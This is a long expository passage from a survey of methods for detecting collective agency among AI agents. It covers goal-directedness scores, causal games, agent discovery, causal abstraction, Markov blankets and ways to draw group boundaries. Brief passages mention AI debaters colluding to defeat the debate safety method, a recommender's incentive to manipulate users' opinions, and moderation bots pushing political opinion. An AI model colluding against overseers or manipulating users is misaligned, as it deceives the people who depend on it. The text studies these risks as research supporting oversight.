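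Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG models a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it, which is especially a problem for groups. When two mice go after the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Game theory can handle small cases by finding Nash equilibria, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An investigator can avoid some of this work by fitting member-level models to observed behaviour instead of deriving them from each member's reasoning. But she will rarely know that she has found the best models, and a set that is too weak will make the group look more purposeful than it is.

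They accept that the scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. For a group of AI agents, those assumptions include who counts as a member, which outcomes the investigator distinguished and which member-level models she tried. If adding a clock reading to those models removes the gain, the original score reflected information she had left out of them.

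## Causal models that locate agency in a group

To find out whether the two agents on different servers wanted to stay apart or were just following scripts tied to the same clock, an investigator has to change their situation, and she needs a model that predicts what would happen under each explanation. Causal models can do this. Researchers have used them to define an agent by how its choices would change in other circumstances, and have recently extended the definition to groups.

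### Diagrams that include decisions

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An *influence diagram* adds nodes for decisions and for the decision-maker's utility. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published a version for several agents, the *multi-agent influence diagram*, in which every decision and every utility belongs to a particular agent.

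*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates such diagrams with a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system takes the worker's education as input but not their temperament, so the diagram has an arrow to the hiring decision from education but none from temperament. The worker gains 5 from getting a job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

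Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one Nash equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. A worker who skipped university would not get the job. The firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring a graduate and would lose 0.5 on average by rejecting one.

The arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams don't have to be causal, so the diagrams cannot always show what an intervention would do. In a *causal game*, the arrows are causal. The effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents can adjust to it. Suppose the government closes the universities. If the hiring system keeps its old rule, it rejects everybody. If the firm learns of the closure in time to rewrite the rule, it hires everybody, since that is still better for it than hiring nobody. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a post-policy intervention, because it comes after the agents have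 fixed their rules, and the second a pre-policy intervention.

To represent these adjustments, they give every variable in the diagram a *mechanism variable*. For a decision, this is the rule the agent follows, such as "hire only graduates". For any other variable, it is the set of probabilities that govern it, such as the share of hard workers. Arrows between mechanism variables show which rules would change if another mechanism variable changed. If the share of hard workers fell from half to a quarter, the firm would do better to hire nobody, so an arrow runs from that share to the hiring rule. No arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows the hiring rule gains nothing from knowing the reasons for it.

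The model also needs an assumption about how agents choose their rules. The usual one is *best response*, which means each agent picks a rule that maximises its own expected utility, given the other agents' rules. If the game has several equilibria, an investigator can ask whether an intervention would have the same effect in all of them.

### Finding agents by changing what their actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanism variables to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. A firm that has found the most profitable price, however, would charge a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A test that considers only actual behaviour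 could mistake the rock for an agent, an objection that Kenton and colleagues raise to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices.

In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose 75 percent of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the mouse reached its chosen square only 25 percent of the time because the ice was more slippery, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would choose left.

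An experimenter who does not know which parts of a system are agents can look for them as follows.

1. Hold all variables fixed except two, change one of them and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, mechanism variables included. For the mouse, arrows run to its decision rule from the slipperiness of the ice and from the probabilities for the cheese.
2. Check whether the system responds to each of these things for its own sake. If the cheese turned up at random wherever the mouse went, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese.
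3. Disconnect the decision from all its effects. A mouse whose choice no longer moves it anywhere has no reason to adjust its rule. If a rule still responds, it was not responding for the sake of the consequences.
4. Label the variables whose rules pass these checks as decisions, and the things they respond to for their own sake as utilities. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to one agent.

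To apply the test to the two servers, an investigator would change the machines so that two agents get faster service when they share a server than when they use separate ones, then give the agents time to notice. Agents that had separated to avoid delays would start sharing a server, while scripts tied to a clock would stay on separate ones.

The procedure needs a great many experiments. With only ten two-valued variables, there are 90 ordered pairs to check and 256 settings of the other eight variables for each pair. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but require further assumptions. They prove that their own method recovers the right diagram, assuming that agents maximise expected utility in every situation and that the experimenter can freely choose how any variable depends on its causes. Neither assumption holds for language-model agents.

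Their definition has the awkward result that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewired heater. The same applies to a trained program whose policy no longer changes. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs would count as agents while they were learning but not after the experimenters switched learning off.

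A causal model that includes how a system was created can reveal influence that a diagram of the finished system omits. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. They point out that developers commonly build such models from data on past users. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The recommender's policy would therefore depend on how its recommendations affect people, although researchers had suggested that this design would give it no incentive to manipulate their opinions. An investigator could look for the same dependence in the moderation bots that push political opinion in one direction.

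The last step of the procedure groups decisions by agent, but it is unreliable as a test for collective agents because it merges separate agents that share a utility. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a robot helps a person without knowing exactly what she wants. The two see different things and make separate decisions, but the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent because they have the same utility. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to fix in later work. An investigator who relied on this step would find a collective agent wherever members shared a goal, including among Carlini's sixteen agents as they overwrote one another's fixes.

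The procedure can also miss an agent. If two agents can only do each other favours, each one's decision directly affects only the other's utility. The procedure may then classify an agent's decision as a chance event, even if the agent does the favour to get one back.

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's method gives only a yes or no, whereas their own measure, MEG, gives a degree of goal-directedness. They also object that the method's answer depends on whether the modeller includes the mechanism variables in the diagram. The same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram with these variables but not in one without them.

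### When a simpler model is accurate

Jørgensen and colleagues presented their theory of collective agency at a conference on causal learning in April 2026. They compare a detailed model of a group's members with a simpler model in which one decision-maker replaces them. Under their theory, the group is a collective agent if the simpler model is a valid *causal abstraction* of the detailed one, meaning that both predict the same effects from interventions, and if its decision-maker behaves rationally with respect to some utility function.

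The queue example shows how abstraction works without involving goals. A detailed model has a variable for each of the ten agents' speeds, while a simpler model has one variable for their total speed. If somebody slows one agent by two jobs an hour, the total falls by two, and both models predict the same change in the queue. The simpler model is accurate because the queue depends only on the total. If only one agent could process refunds, slowing that agent would affect the queue differently from slowing another by the same amount, and the total would no longer be enough to predict the change.

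Three translations connect the models. One says which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, and it may leave some of them out. Another, written τ, converts the values of those variables. The third, written ω, converts an intervention on the detailed mechanisms into an intervention on the simple ones. For every intervention *y* that ω can convert, the models have to satisfy

distribution of τ(detailed variables) after *y* = distribution of simple variables after ω(*y*).

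In other words, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying the intervention and then running the simple model. The abstraction is *strong* if, in addition, every intervention on the simple model corresponds to a possible intervention on the detailed one.

The decision-maker in the simple model is an agent if its rule is a rational response, usually a best response, in every setting the model allows. Kenton and colleagues represent utility as a variable in the diagram. Jørgensen and colleagues instead treat it as a function of the variables, because goals can overlap. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, separate utility nodes for them would be logically connected, so an experimenter could not change one without changing the other.

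### The actor and the critic, worked out

The actor-critic algorithm, in which the actor follows the critic's ratings and the critic tries to predict the reward, is small enough to check by hand. There are two actions and two states. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's best prediction for action 0 is

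*q*₀ = *s*₀*r*₁ + (1 − *s*₀)*r*₀,

and its prediction for action 1 has the same form. The actor takes the action with the higher rating. For example, let *s*₀ = 0.3 and *s*₁ = 0.9.

| Chance of reward in state 0 | Chance of reward in state 1 | Rating of action 0 | Rating of action 1 | Actor takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.74 | Action 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.26 | Action 0 |

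Whatever probabilities an experimenter chooses, the critic's ratings equal the expected rewards, so the actor does what a single reward-maximiser would do. A model with one reward-maximising agent and no critic is therefore a strong abstraction of the detailed model.

If an experimenter froze the critic's ratings and changed what the actions led to, the actor would make the same choice as before. It would choose differently only if the critic were free to respond to the change. The critic adjusts to the new outcomes and the actor takes the action, so someone who examined only the actor would miss the adjustment.

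Kenton and colleagues had suggested the single-agent model without showing why it was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues have now shown that it is accurate. The model matters because of a puzzle that the safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019 about the diagrams researchers use to work out which variables an agent has an incentive to influence. The actor-critic system is trying, in the ordinary sense, to influence both the state and the reward. The single-agent model includes this incentive, but a seemingly reasonable diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system is not trying to influence either.

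The single-agent model covers interventions on the actions, states and rewards, but not on the critic, which is not part of the model. If somebody tampers with the critic's ratings, the actor will follow the altered ratings instead of the reward, and the model won't predict this. A valid single-agent model can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when an investigator removes or alters a member of the group.

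### Members that never change their rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules some collective agents out. Suppose the single-decision-maker model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. Suppose also that

- the rule of every member that the decision-maker stands for stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and
- the translation never merges different pieces of information on which the members act.

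Then the decision-maker is not a non-trivial agent, because its way of acting is the same in all settings of its surroundings.

The proof compares any two such settings. Since the abstraction is strong, each corresponds to an intervention on the detailed model. The members respond to what they see in the same way after both interventions, so the simplified group does too.

The condition on information is needed because an oversimplified model can make fixed rules look flexible. Suppose a team of agents approves every refund under £50 and refuses all others, and the model records each request but not its amount. If customers start asking for larger sums, the approval rate might fall from 90 to 10 percent. In the model, the team would appear to have become stricter, even though no agent had changed its rule.

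In version A of the queue example, each agent always completes 1 + 0.05*Q* jobs an hour, so the result rules out a non-trivial collective agent. In version B, the answer depends on how one models *b*, the number in the shared note. If *b* is an ordinary variable that the agents read and edit, their rules for reading and editing it never change, and the result rules out such an agent here too. But if *b* is part of the rule that sets the group's speed, that rule changes with the number of arriving jobs, and the result does not apply. One could then describe version B as a single agent whose goal is to keep 100 jobs waiting, at least at the arrival rates it can handle.

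The same choice arises with language-model agents. When an agent reads that an approach has failed and tries another, it can be described as changing its policy. It can also be described as following one enormous fixed rule for turning text into text, since its weights usually don't change while it works. The first description is more useful for predicting what the agent will do, and if we adopt it, we can conclude little about capable models from the theorem.

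Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this to check debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded. But a debater must respond to its circumstances to argue well, so the present theorem is unlikely to rule out collusion. The theorem would be more useful for groups of simple scripts. Jørgensen and colleagues offer it only as a first example of what a fuller theory might prove.

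### Two agents with the same goal

Agents with identical goals may not form a collective agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the same payoff.

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two agents that each respond optimally to the other may also pick 1 and 1, but they may instead stay at 0 and 0, because an agent that switches alone from there lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The abstraction fails because the detailed model has two possible outcomes and the single-agent model has only one.

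The result changes if the agents reason differently. An agent with what Jørgensen and colleagues call *first mover rationality* chooses as if the other will adapt to its choice. If both reason this way, each picks 1, expecting the other to follow, and the pair behaves like one agent. Each must know that the other is an agent and what it wants. Jørgensen and colleagues note that AI systems may interact with copies of themselves or be able to read one another's parameters, which could make other forms of reasoning relevant. An investigator could start a pair of language-model agents at 0 and 0, tell them the payoffs and see whether they move away from that state.

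Whether a shared goal produces a collective agent depends on the situation as well as on the members. Sometimes a shared goal is enough even when each member only makes its best response to the others. For example, if ten server agents all want to minimise total delay, they cannot get stuck in an arrangement with more than the minimum delay, whatever the speed of server B. A model that records only how many agents use each server could therefore treat the ten as one agent that responds correctly to changes in B's speed.

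### Countries that vote on pollution

Voting rules provide a larger example. List and Pettit's conditions for group agency led to the question of which rules make a group's judgements consistent. Jørgensen and colleagues ask instead which rules make a group predictable as a single agent. Their simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

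*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from everyone's. In the detailed model, the result is an equilibrium among all the citizens. The experimenters intervene by reducing *a*, as a tax or a campaign might.

In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form. Setting the derivative of that utility to zero gives the country's pollution as

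*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*,

where α measures how much the country gains from polluting and δ how much it minds the world total, both relative to how quickly the gains run out. To estimate δ, the experimenters changed preferences only in the other countries and fitted a straight line to the country's response. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to convert the citizens' changed preferences into a value of α for each country, and tested it on 500 new ones.

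The experiments used three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it picks the median of the levels that citizens vote for. Under a random dictator, it picks what one randomly chosen citizen wants. The baseline always predicted what the countries would do without any intervention or, for the random dictator, what they would do on average.

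| Voting rule | Error of the collective model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result is mainly a check on the method. A sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the utility assumed for the country, so the collective model is exactly right under this rule, and the remaining error comes from the network. Success was not guaranteed under median voting, because the country follows its median voter, and a different citizen may become the median when circumstances change.

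The percentages make the collective model look better than it may be. The baseline ignores the intervention, so it is much easier to beat than a good member-level model would be. The collective model is also very flexible. For any five pollution levels, there are five values of α that produce exactly those levels, and the network could use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to choose them. The model could therefore in principle match almost any rule that depends only on preferences, including rules that no rational agent would follow. A stricter test would let a country's α depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the country responds to its neighbours as the equation requires. The straight-line fit for δ is closer to such a test than the headline errors are.

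Under the random dictator, the outcome depends on a draw that is not an input to the network. The failure shows that no single set of preferences describes the country across draws. If the same citizen were dictator every time, the collective model would be exact, because the country would have that citizen's utility function. So a successful abstraction can show that a group behaves like one agent even when one member makes all the decisions.

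### Choices the model cannot make for the investigator

Requiring a non-trivial agent rules out the utility function that gives every outcome the same number, but it leaves many others. For example, a group that wants to minimise the queue's distance from 100 may behave identically to one that wants to minimise the square of that distance, and an investigator can then accept either description.

A wrong choice of variables is more serious. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a model omits what an agent cares about, the procedure will label the nearest causes of that thing as the agent's goals. Suppose the queue agents care about customer complaints, and a long queue causes complaints. If the model had no variable for complaints, the procedure would label queue length as their goal. If the model omits a decision, the procedure may attribute agency to one of the decision's effects. Kenton and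 colleagues advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and change. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much detail to include, which can determine whether the procedure finds an agent at all. The modeller also has to decide which members to put in the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues place few restrictions on how interventions translate from one model to the other because they think the right restrictions depend on the case. As the voting simulation illustrates, a sufficiently flexible translation can itself do what the supposed collective agent should be doing. Anyone who claims to have found a collective agent should therefore explain how they chose the translation, and preferably fix it before seeing the results.

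The theory also describes groups that have settled into an equilibrium. It does not depend on how they got there, so it can be used even when nobody understands the learning process. But agents that learn from one another may cycle through strategies indefinitely, which the present models cannot represent. The models can accommodate agents that are only roughly rational, for example by accepting any choice within a small margin of the best one. A wider margin makes it easier to fit real agents, but it also lets more groups qualify as collective agents.

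Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents that communicate directly, share a memory or affect one another through their surroundings, but they do not test any. To do so, an investigator would need a way to change the agents' circumstances and let them find out, as the firm found out when the universities closed. If the agents have no chance to notice the change, a group that carries on as before may still have a collective goal.

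## Markov blankets and active inference

A causal model can test a group only after somebody has decided which variables belong to it. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, a statistical boundary separates a system from its surroundings, and an observer can describe anything that maintains one as acting to make its own expectations come true. Supporters apply the principle at every scale from cells to societies, so it seems to offer a way to both find a group's boundary and test the group for collective goals.

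### Pearl's blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term *Markov blanket* in 1988. A set of variables *b* is a blanket between *x* and *y* if, once we know *b*, learning *y* tells us nothing more about *x*:

p(*x*, *y* | *b*) = p(*x* | *b*) × p(*y* | *b*).

In a simple causal diagram, arrows run from the weather to the number of orders, from orders to the length of a queue, from the queue to customers' delay, and from delay to complaints. Another arrow runs from the number of agents on duty to delay. The queue's Markov blanket consists of its direct cause (orders), its direct effect (delay) and the other direct cause of that effect (agents on duty). Anyone who knows these three can ignore the weather and the complaints when estimating the queue's length. The number of agents matters because a long delay is weaker evidence of a long queue when few agents are working. The same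 rule gives a blanket for any variable in a diagram without loops.

### Friston's four kinds of state

Friston divides the blanket into sensory and active states. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) sets out which kinds of state can directly affect which others. The last column applies this scheme to version B of the queue example.

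| Kind of state | Other kinds that can directly affect it | In version B |
|---|---|---|
| External | Sensory and active | The rate at which customers send jobs |
| Sensory | External and active | The number of jobs waiting |
| Active | Sensory and internal | The speed at which the agents work |
| Internal | Sensory and active | The number *b* in the shared note |

The principle then goes from a boundary to something like a goal in four steps.

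1. The system settles into a steady state, in which it visits some states often and others rarely, with probabilities that stay the same.
2. Each state of the blanket has a *surprise*, −ln p(*b*). If 99 percent of readings put the queue between 90 and 110 jobs, finding it there has a surprise of 0.01 nats. A reading that turns up once in 10,000 has a surprise of 9.2.
3. No system can calculate its surprise without knowing everything about its surroundings. It can have a simplified model of them, *q*, and *free energy* is the surprise plus a penalty for the errors in *q*:

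   *F* = −ln p(*b*) + *D*[*q*(*y*), p(*y* | *b*)].

The penalty *D* is never negative, so free energy is never below the surprise. The system can lower its free energy by improving its model or by acting to get less surprising observations. *Active inference* means doing both.

Suppose the current queue reading has a probability of 0.2 and implies a 0.9 probability that customers are having a busy day. If the group treats busy and quiet days as equally likely, its surprise is 1.61 and its penalty is 0.51, so its free energy is 2.12. Correcting its estimate of a busy day to 0.9 removes the penalty and lowers its free energy to 1.61. To lower it further, the group has to change the reading by working through the queue.

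In active inference, a system's preferences are the states it expects to occupy, and there is no separate utility function. The agents in version B therefore "expect" 100 waiting jobs and work until there are 100.

### A blanket around a group

To apply the theory to a collective, an investigator looks for a blanket around the whole group and asks whether the group's active states keep the group within a limited range of states. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a blanket could form. Each agent has its own blanket, made up of what it observes and what it does. The observations and actions that connect it to other members, such as messages, become internal states of the group, and those that connect it to the outside world form the group's blanket. This requires the agents to affect one another only through their individual blankets.

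The queue example shows a weakness in the second half of the test. On quiet days, both versions "expect" 100 waiting jobs. When arrivals rise and version A settles at 140, readings near 140 become unsurprising. An investigator who then recalculates the probabilities will conclude that version A now "expects" 140, and she will never find that it fails the test. She has to set the range before arrivals change, which turns the test into one for homeostasis with a boundary added.

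### Two models of groups

In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023), Heins, Millidge and colleagues simulated schools of fish-like agents. Each agent tracked its average distance from its neighbours in four sectors of its field of view and expected that distance to drift towards a fixed value. The agent turned towards its neighbours when they were too far away and turned away when they were too close. The simulation had no explicit rule for moving in formation. Schools of 50 travelled in one direction, circled a common centre or moved in disorder, depending on settings such as how precise the agents assumed their senses to be.

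In another experiment, some members of a 30-agent school also expected to be at a target 10 units away. Schools reached the target more often as the share of these informed members rose. They did best when agents gave moderate weight to their neighbours. If agents gave them too little weight, the school tended to split and only the informed members arrived. Too much weight led agents to neglect the information the informed members provided.

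A school can travel to a place most of its members know nothing about because the informed members seek the target and the others try to stay near other members. This fully explains the school's behaviour, even though the school looks as if it has a goal. Heins and colleagues explain the behaviour without defining a Markov blanket for the school as a whole.

They also disturbed between 1 and 25 members of 50-agent schools with false sensations, like those an approaching predator would cause. The whole school turned more strongly when its members could revise their assumptions about sensory noise as they swam. The experimenters left out schools that broke up afterwards, so the results show how far a disturbance spreads but not how reliably a school holds together.

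Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, calculated a free energy for a group. Two agents moved around a ring of 60 cells, and each had a private target and a shared target. One agent sensed its surroundings well and the other badly. In some runs, the weaker agent could work out its position from its partner's movements, an ability the researchers called theory of mind. In some runs, they removed both agents' interest in their private targets, which they called goal alignment. They ran each of the four combinations 180 times. Theory of mind alone helped the weaker agent but did not appear to lower the group's free energy. Goal alignment alone lowered it, and the two together lowered it most.

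This is weak evidence for a collective goal. The "group" consists of many copies of the pair, each on its own ring, so the pairs never meet. The group has no active states, and the modellers stipulated that it "expects" its agents to be near their food. Switching off the private targets sends more agents to the shared one, so a measure that rises with the number of agents there is almost bound to improve. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that goal alignment may seem artificial. They also sketch an extension in which the group would act on its surroundings, as the test for a collective requires.

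Recent work has brought these ideas to language models. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats an agent, such as a language model, as a set of probabilities for different outcomes, and examines how several agents could combine into one coherent higher-level agent. Its standard set-up requires the members to act as one, so it cannot be used to test whether a particular group does. *Orchestrator* (2025) uses active inference to design multi-agent systems that carry out long tasks, which is a different problem from finding out what an existing group is pursuing.

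### Is the boundary in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that writers on the free-energy principle confuse two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for reasoning about a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Pearl blankets have empirical support but can settle few philosophical questions. Friston blankets could settle more, but they depend on strong theoretical assumptions.

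The queue diagram shows why the difference matters. If nobody had recorded the number of orders, the queue's blanket would have included the weather instead, even though the queue itself would have been the same. Similarly, whether a blanket encloses ten agents or eleven might depend on whether the investigator logged their shared calendar.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. That seems reasonable for practical purposes. A boundary that appears under many choices of variables is better evidence of something real than one that appears in a single set of logs.

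### Too rare or too common

Aguilera and colleagues asked how often the theory's conditions hold in very simple systems, with linear equations, weak interactions and random noise. They found that the pattern of influences in the table above does not guarantee a blanket. The inside and outside may both carry traces of an earlier state of the blanket that its present state no longer shows. With one variable of each kind and equal noise in all of them, their formula implies a leftover correlation between inside and outside of about

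(*c*₁*c*₂ + *c*₃*c*₄)/4,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the strengths with which the sensory state affects the outside and the inside, and *c*₃ and *c*₄ are the same for the active state. If all four are 0.1, the correlation is only 0.005, so a blanket is a good approximation. The approximation gets worse as the interactions get stronger.

The rest of the theory requires more than a Markov blanket. Aguilera and colleagues show that, in these systems, influences across the boundary would have to be symmetric, with each side of a link affecting the other equally. Such symmetry is unusual in living things, and there is no reason to expect it between a team of agents and its customers. Even where the conditions hold, the average tendency the theory describes may predict a system's behavior poorly. In one of their examples, the system spirals towards a resting point while the average tendency points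 away from it.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that missing connections alone do not guarantee a blanket. They argue that a blanket becomes likely in large systems if each part interacts only with nearby parts, and suggest individuals in a collective as a possible case. They leave checking whether realistic models meet this condition to later work. The condition is plausible for fish but less plausible for software agents that all read and edit one file, because every agent is then a neighbour of all the others.

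Memory adds to the problem. If a customer gives an agent a delivery code in the morning, both may still have it in the afternoon, when nothing at the boundary shows it. The investigator can correct for much of this by using the complete log of what crossed the boundary, not just the boundary's present state.

The opposite complaint is that blankets are too easy to find. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) accepts that any system with a blanket can be shown to engage in active inference. Raja and colleagues questioned the scope of the free energy principle in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), which prompted a published comment, *One person's modus ponens* (2022). An investigator who tolerates small leaks may find blankets around one agent, five of the ten, or all ten and some of their customers.

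Pearl's formula is also symmetric between the two sides of a blanket. If the queue and the agents' speed form a blanket for the agents, they also form one for the customers, who then count as a system that senses the agents' work and acts by sending jobs. Kaufmann and colleagues embrace this symmetry and describe the environment as refining its own model of the agent.

The two complaints are compatible. Exact blankets are rare and approximate ones are common, so whether a group counts as having a blanket depends on how large a leak the investigator will tolerate, and the definition does not set a limit.

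### Members that last for minutes

The theory is even harder to apply to networks of AI agents, because an operator can start, copy and shut down members within minutes. A network that exists for twenty minutes may never reach a steady state, and it provides little data. Detecting a leftover correlation of 0.1 four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, takes about 780 independent readings, and detecting one of 0.005 takes more than 300,000. One reading a second for twenty minutes gives only 1,200, and these are far from independent because each resembles the one before. Pooling many short runs would help if the runs were similar enough.

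Persistence is a poor measure of success for such a network. A team of agents that finishes writing a compiler and shuts down has achieved its goal, although its blanket no longer exists. The theory can represent such a goal as an expected end state, as it does for the agents on the ring, but somebody then has to specify that state.

*From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* allows for agents whose blankets change over time. An investigator would need a rule for telling whether a blanket has changed or a new one has replaced it. In version B, she could define the internal state as whatever number is in the shared note, regardless of which agents are running. An operator could then replace all ten agents every five minutes without changing the division into four kinds of state. This definition would not work if the group's information existed only in the agents' contexts, because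 shutting down the agents would erase it.

Copying causes a different problem. If an operator copies a running agent and puts the copy to work for another company, agents inside and outside the group share information that no message carried across the boundary. Likewise, if the developer updates a model that runs on both sides, agents on both sides may change their behavior at the same time. The investigator therefore has to log copying and updates along with messages, files and actions.

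With such a log, an investigator can use Pearl's formula without relying on Friston's theory. If the inside and outside of the group remain correlated after she accounts for everything in the log, either something unlogged is crossing the boundary or a common cause is affecting both sides. She should look for the source of the correlation before running any experiment that relies on cutting the group's channels.

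## Deciding who belongs to the collective

An investigator has to decide where a group's boundary is before logging what crosses it. The other tests need the same decision, because a perturbation has to come from outside the group, a goal-based model has to predict the actions of a specified group, and a causal abstraction has to represent particular members. There are usually many possible boundaries. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that *n* variables can be divided into a system and its surroundings in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. Ten agents, a shared note and a manager, counting each as one variable, can be divided in 4,094 ways.

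A narrow boundary can leave out the part that steers the collective, while a wide one can include the disturbances it responds to. If customers count as part of the queue group, a rise in orders no longer comes from outside, so the group has nothing to counteract. In Samengo's example of the gas and the demon at the door, including the demon also removes the apparent goal, because the demon's memory keeps a record of where every molecule started.

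### Counting interactions

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) proposed identifying social groups by who interacts with whom instead of who lives near whom. A system is *nearly decomposable* if there is "much denser and more rapid interaction within the components" than between them (Augier and Simon, quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*). Applying the rule requires only a log of interactions. If agents 1 to 5 message one another constantly, agents 6 to 10 do the same, and the two sets exchange one message an hour, the rule gives two groups of five.

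Which systems belong to the collective depends on how long the investigator watches. According to George Mason University, Simon described the parts of a nearly decomposable system as independent in the short run but dependent on one another in the long run. For example, a single message an hour between two AI systems may have no effect on their behavior over a morning but a large effect over a month.

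Frequent interactions can also be unimportant. Suppose customers send 60 jobs an hour and a manager edits the shared note twice a day. Counting interactions would make the customers stronger candidates for membership than the manager. The agents in version B never message one another, so counting messages would split them into ten separate groups. Weighting each interaction by its effect would help, but measuring effects usually takes experiments.

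### Switching parts on and off

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a rule called *mutual manipulability*, based on such experiments. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part's activity changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part's activity. Critics objected that a whole cannot cause changes in its own parts, because those changes are part of what the whole is doing.

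Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer by treating a mechanism as a process with a beginning and an end. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. To show that a certain neuron belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter establishes that

- the neuron fires when a touch makes the worm reverse;
- silencing the neuron prevents or alters the reversal;
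- stimulating the neuron makes the worm reverse.

The neuron's activity must be the same kind and similar in strength each time. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but a light touch never does, so this effect is irrelevant to how the worm reverses.

Now suppose that only a human manager writes *b*, the number in version B's shared note. The process begins when arrivals rise from 60 to 80 jobs an hour, and it ends with the agents completing 80 an hour with 100 waiting. When arrivals rise, the manager raises *b* from 1 to 3. If an investigator stops her from raising it, the agents complete only 60 jobs an hour with 100 waiting, and the queue grows to 140. If the investigator asks her to raise *b* to 3 on a quiet day, the agents complete 80 an hour with 100 waiting. She passes the test, so she is part of the mechanism that keeps the queue at 100.

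A part of the mechanism can still fail the test. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the axle between the pedals, and the bicycle won't work without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by altering the bracket. The disk that stores the shared note is similar. The test can also miss a part that has a backup. Craver and colleagues mention the kidneys, since a person who loses one can usually rely on the other. If one queue agent drops out at 80 arrivals an hour, the manager can raise *b* to about 3.9 and keep the queue at 100, so the experiment would miss that agent's contribution.

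The rule also requires the investigator to name an activity first. Craver and colleagues say that there are mechanisms for the things a worm does, but no mechanism for the worm as such. The same ten agents could therefore have one boundary for regulating the queue and another for paying refunds.

### Predicting the group's own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, start from measurements over time and look for aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. Their basic score is the mutual information between a system's state *S* at one step and its state at the next:

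*A*\* = *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ).

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle the result of a fair coin toss. A second quantity,

*nC* = *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *E*ₙ | *S*ₙ),

measures how much the surroundings *E* add to the prediction once we know the system's own state. A high *nC* suggests that the boundary has left something out.

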